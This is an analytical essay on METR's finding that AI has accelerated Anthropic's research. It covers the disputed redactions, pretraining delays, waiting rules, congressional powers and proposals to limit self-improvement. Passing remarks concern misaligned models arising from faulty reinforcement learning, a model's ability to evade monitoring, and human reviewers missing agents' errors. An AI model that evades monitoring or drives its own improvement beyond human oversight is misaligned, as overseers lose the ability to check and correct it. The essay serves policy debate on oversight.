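The Associated Press reported in a November 5 headline that Anthropic was rapidly accelerating AI development "amid slowdown calls". Chan and Huamani noted that METR was still collecting its evidence when Amodei urged the industry to slow down. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

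Others had doubted the company's sincerity before METR published its assessment. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the June essay was a genuine call to slow down and suspected that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, responded to the September essay within a week in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but observed that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was very concerned, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

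Delaying the share sale would not have slowed research immediately, since Anthropic already had plenty of cash. But Anthropic will use the proceeds to buy chips, and having more chips for experiments speeds up progress, so Karpf's example is fair.

A coordinated slowdown could also benefit the leading company. If every developer slowed by the same proportion, their ranking would not change, and Amodei presented a coordinated slowdown as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. However, Karpf notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal. If its main effect were to protect Anthropic's lead, its rivals would have had good reason to object.

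### Whether the speedup contradicts the warning

Amodei gave faster progress as his first reason for wanting to slow down, so METR's finding supports his warning, even though his own company is contributing to that progress.

METR's figures also can't show that Anthropic ignored its own advice. They compare the year from October 2025 with the period before it, and METR finished its work less than seven weeks after the essay appeared. Anthropic must have done most of the research behind the models in METR's graph before Amodei called for a slowdown. Testing whether he meant it would require data from the months since then.

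But the warning was much vaguer than it could have been. Amodei called the acceleration drastic but gave no figure for Anthropic in his opening argument. Few readers of the public Risk Report from four weeks earlier would have guessed that the report and Amodei were describing nearly the same pace. If the acceleration was the reason for alarm, the best evidence for it was the estimate in the private version of the report. The public first learned of that estimate from METR.

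### Whether one company can slow down alone

Anthropic answered the charge differently in its June essay. It argued that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause because it would mainly change which lab is ahead.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley illustrates this with numbers. In the example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely, so it is rational for Anthropic to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop first.

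But a rival can make the same calculation in its own favor. If each company thinks it is the safer one, each keeps racing, and at least one of them is wrong. The calculation also considers only racing and stopping, not the options in between. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a two-month lead could use six weeks of it for safety work and still be ahead.

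Slowing the leader may slow the followers as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He defends being ahead because a leading company has more influence on how its rivals behave. He calls this a race to the top, in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices if those practices attract staff and customers. But he also thinks this works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses the concession about acceleration against him, arguing that Anthropic's speed encourages others to speed up too and that the safety standards it sets in return are woefully inadequate.

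The front-runner argument is therefore a good reason not to stop indefinitely, but it only weakly justifies refusing any slowdown. Anthropic's decision in November supports this conclusion.

### What Anthropic did on its own in November

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He called the delay very substantial in such a close race. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

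Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from improving models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company did not pause smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time.

Anthropic's internal index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, so a six-week delay amounts to about 3.3 points, or nearly three months of progress at the old pace. That is a real loss, but a single delay moves the trend line later without making it less steep, and Amodei had asked for a slower rate of improvement. To get from twice its old pace back to the old one through delays alone, Anthropic would have to make no progress for half of every year.

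Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait gives researchers time to study the new model before it influences its successor. Amodei proposes that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The rule does very little to slow research. Suppose a new model would make research 10% faster than the previous one did. Researchers can keep using the older model during the 14 days, so they lose only about a day and a half of progress. Even with a 90-day wait, they would lose only nine days. The loss is larger if each new model helps much more than the last, which is when slowing down would matter most.

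The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This keeps dangerous abilities away from the public, but it doesn't necessarily slow research, because Anthropic's staff can use models that customers can't. It also leaves outsiders with less to measure.

On LessWrong, the commenter Archimedes asked whether the training delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training. Another commenter replied that someone inside Anthropic would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. Evaluators with employee-like access could settle the question by checking the training schedule from October and whether the chips reserved for November's run were used for something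 else.

### Whether letting METR in counts in Anthropic's favour

Anthropic can also point out that the public knows about the doubling because the company invited METR in. Chan and Huamani considered the findings significant because most information about AI and its risks comes from the companies themselves. METR began work a month before Amodei's essay, so Anthropic can't have arranged the assessment to answer criticism of the essay.

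This is a good answer to the accusation that Anthropic hid its pace, but openness about speed is different from restraint. The disclosure also did no obvious harm to the company. Investors like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before, and two weeks after METR announced the finding, they paid 34% more than the offer price for Anthropic's shares. The rise had many possible causes, but the finding clearly did not deter buyers. A more convincing test of Anthropic's openness is whether it lets evaluators publish something that would hurt its sales.

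Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors, Karpf argues, because the government can punish them. METR can only publish, and Anthropic can redact what METR publishes.

### What the listing rewards

Selling shares gives a company reasons both to publish information and to withhold it. A company that misleads investors risks lawsuits, so its lawyers tend to list every conceivable danger in the filing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

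Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Such warnings protect the company whether the danger is remote or imminent, so their length is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. Anthropic's later admission that it had met its own acceleration threshold was more informative.

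The filing also describes self-improving AI as a business plan. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic had used the same phrase in its June essay for a future stage in which Claude continuously improves itself. Six weeks before the filing, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

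This is the strongest evidence for the charge of inconsistency, though the two statements can be reconciled. A company can plan around current rules while asking for stricter ones, and the speed limit Amodei now proposes is meant to prevent only full recursive self-improvement. But in that case, investors have bought into a plan that the chief executive wants the law to restrict.

Shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to go faster, because the founders keep control through a special class of share. The company's spending commitments may put more pressure on it. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion before the share sale. The $81.3 billion from new shareholders brings its cash to only about a quarter of those commitments. Most of the rest will probably have to come from customers, who can switch to a rival with better models.

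Employees also have a stake, since they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). The people METR interviewed between August and October may therefore have stood to gain within weeks if investors believed that AI was transforming the company's research. An interview or an emoji in an internal poll is unlikely to move a share price, so this incentive probably distorted their answers less than ordinary enthusiasm did. The incentive is stronger for the executives who decide which measurements to release, because they can choose between figures that impress investors and figures that worry regulators, although evidence that the pace of progress had doubled would do both.

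## How governments and commentators responded

On November 27, three weeks after METR published its assessment, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report's redactions. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne asked for the full text, or some other access to the redacted material, and the basis for each redaction. He gave the company a week to respond. His committee had opened an inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance in September and had already questioned senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

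White replied on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious, but would not hand over the text. White gave the risk of helping competitors as the only reason for all the redactions, leaving most of Byrne's second request unanswered. A fuller answer was possible, since METR had gone through Anthropic's redactions one by one in March without revealing what they covered.

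Byrne replied to White the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this did not justify withholding them from a committee doing essential scrutiny. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

His argument is good because White's stated worry was that rivals would learn the details, and MPs don't build AI models, though a leak is still possible. The committee would also need specialists to interpret the material, since METR itself found that much of it had several plausible readings. As a compromise, the government's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on model safety, could read the full text and advise the committee.

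### What the two legislatures can compel

In his December letter, Byrne did not invoke his committee's formal power to send for people, papers and records. That power is hard to enforce. If someone refuses, the committee can complain to the whole House, which can declare the person in contempt, but the House has not fined anyone since 1666. The power also applies only within the UK. In 2018, another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents by ordering an American businessman to hand over his copies while he was visiting London. Byrne's committee could summon White, but its power does not reach Anthropic's head office in San Francisco.

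The US Congress has much more power over an American company. In his response to METR's assessment, Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full text, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested. A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents. Anyone who defies one from Congress risks prosecution and up to a year in prison, and Congress can also ask a court to enforce it. A trade secret or confidentiality agreement is not enough by itself to justify refusing, so Congress could also demand the text from METR.

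Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, including the committees that issue subpoenas. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes. A president can't veto a subpoena, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute people who ignore one, so the threat of a subpoena is weaker if the administration sides with the company.

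Mowshowitz also wants Congress to ask for everything else Anthropic knows about the subject. METR saw only what Anthropic chose to provide, and publishing METR's full text would not fix that. Congress could demand analyses that METR never received and question staff under oath. But companies may be less willing to let evaluators in if doing so leads to a subpoena.

### What a law would count as self-improvement

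Lawmakers who want to regulate self-improving AI have to define it first. Lorica wrote the day after the assessment that METR's findings brought two questions into sharper focus: what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, and what meaningful independent evaluation would require. The definition matters a great deal because Anthropic would meet some plausible versions and not others:

| Possible definition | Anthropic's position in autumn 2026 | What a regulator would have to measure |
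|---|---|---|
| AI builds its successor with no human involvement | Not met | Whether people still take a real part in the work |
| AI leads most of the research | Not met, at about 26% in August | AI's role in a large sample of tasks |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Met, according to Anthropic's November 10 filing, though METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 | The pace, the earlier pace and the cause of the difference |
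| Better AI keeps research accelerating with no other extra inputs | Probably not met, on rough estimates | How much each new model adds to research effort |

METR's methods address the doubling most directly, but their results are too uncertain to support a legal limit that a company could challenge in court. The share of research that AI leads would be easier to audit. Anthropic had Claude grade about 15,000 tasks, and an outside team could have people regrade a random sample of 400. The sampling error would be only about four percentage points in either direction. The auditors would still have to agree on what "leading" means and check that the records cover all the important work.

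In December, Lorica named two things to watch closely in 2027: AI's share of model development and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI systems. Lorica thinks both deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in his November 30 essay, and White's letter to the committee presented them alongside METR's findings as part of Anthropic's response to faster progress. As Stanton describes them, companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models and could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would have access much like an employee's. The last two principles are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement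 and a broader limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block models would cover internal training and use as well as commercial releases. METR's findings are a good argument for this, because a model can speed up research for months before release, and a law that applied only at release would not cover that period.

The speed limit is harder to write. Amodei defines full recursive self-improvement as a process without human involvement, so a company might comply by having someone approve each step without properly examining it. The waiting period he suggests is more practical. It would be a longer version of Anthropic's own 14-day rule for models with "significantly greater capabilities". An evaluator with the kind of access METR now has inside the company could check it from two dates, when training ended and when researchers first used the model to improve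 later ones.

Deciding which models are "significantly" better is harder. The possible error in a single model's index score is about as large as the gain Anthropic's models now make in two months. A company that updated its models every few weeks might never trigger the wait. Lawmakers could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period instead of with its predecessor.

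The industry-wide limit would create a different problem for METR's methods. METR took its 1.9 from an index that Anthropic builds largely out of private tests. A limit on the annual rise would give Anthropic a legal reason to keep the scores low, which it did not have when METR made its assessment. The company could drop the tests on which its models were improving fastest, and outsiders would struggle to notice. A regulator would therefore need its own secret tests, and would have to keep replacing them as models mastered them.

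Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. But Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Christiano, whose new predictions Mowshowitz counts among the reactions to METR, has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. A pause on large training runs would be easier to check than a speed limit because nobody would have to estimate a rate of progress, but it would not stop the smaller experiments that lead to better algorithms.

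### Limiting the chips used for research

Tadepalli's proposal to restrict research compute, which follows from his challenge to METR's 80% figure, would limit those experiments.

By Greenblatt's constants, if a regulator halved the research compute of a company running at twice its old pace, algorithmic progress would slow by about 27%, and the company would still improve its models about 1.55 times as fast as it used to. Returning it to the old pace would take a cut of about 87%, and even that would not last if AI kept making the researchers more productive. The exponents behind these figures are uncertain, but a limit on compute would clearly have to be severe to undo the whole acceleration.

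A regulator would have to measure how many hours of chip time go to experiments. That is easier than measuring a speedup, because companies already track what their chips are doing. METR could use its access to internal records to extend the snapshot Anthropic published in September.

The main difficulty is classification, because a company could describe an experiment as safety work or product development, and many experiments do serve several purposes. The regulator would also have to decide whether chips running Claude for a researcher count as research compute. If they don't, a company could use its spare chips to run more AI researchers. Anthropic withdrew a similar question from METR's assessment, so a regulator would probably need a legal right to the data.

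### OpenAI's limit and Kaplan's reply

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal is a less direct response to METR, since it starts from OpenAI's own data, but it addresses the same fear that progress will get out of control.

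Pachocki had suggested using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set such limits. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. They did not name an outside body to check that companies respect the limits.

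Loss has some advantages over the measures METR used. Nobody has to write new benchmarks when models improve, and evaluators can calculate loss without asking staff for their impressions. It reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. Mowshowitz quoted a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who considered loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone because much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

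On December 4, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three drawbacks of using loss to set a limit. One is that loss misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss but scores 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

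Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, noting that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a million. Its loss on those tokens is 13.8, which raises its average loss by about 0.07. At the recent pace that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's data, this increase would hide about five months of progress. An inspector would soon spot a missing letter, but a subtle change to the training data could be much harder to find.

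The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection is stronger than the one about missing capabilities, because a regulator can measure capabilities separately but can't easily undo an incentive to use a riskier method.

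Larsen and colleagues draw on the AI Futures Project's METR-based forecasts to argue for slowing down. They think a simple limit on loss for the next few months would still be good, though less good than other proposals. Kaplan would combine loss with three other measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

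METR tried to estimate that last measure at Anthropic, so Kaplan's version would still need an assessment like METR's, with all its uncertainty. Measuring loss could make such an assessment more reliable if evaluators tested every company's models on the same secret text instead of on each company's own code. This would make the figures comparable but would not prevent deliberate gaming.

### Keeping people in charge

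Kaplan and White both present limits on self-improvement as a way to keep people involved in AI development. A wider dispute began in November over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. It concerned who should govern rather than the pace of research, so it was not a response to METR's figures. On November 25, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over such power, and in many cases should. The story also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, both publicly supported keeping humans in charge, but neither named Anthropic.

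Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story.

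AI research does not fit neatly on either side of Amodei's distinction. Running an experiment is a task, but thousands of experiments together determine what the next model can do and how it behaves. Human reviewers see only a tiny fraction of what Anthropic's agents do, so people could keep the formal right to decide but no longer know what they are approving.

METR's interviews show that people still choose the goals, but they don't show how well people would notice if the work went wrong. A regulator could measure this by planting known errors in the agents' research and counting how many the human reviewers catch. It could also order staff to stop an agent mid-task and time how long that takes.
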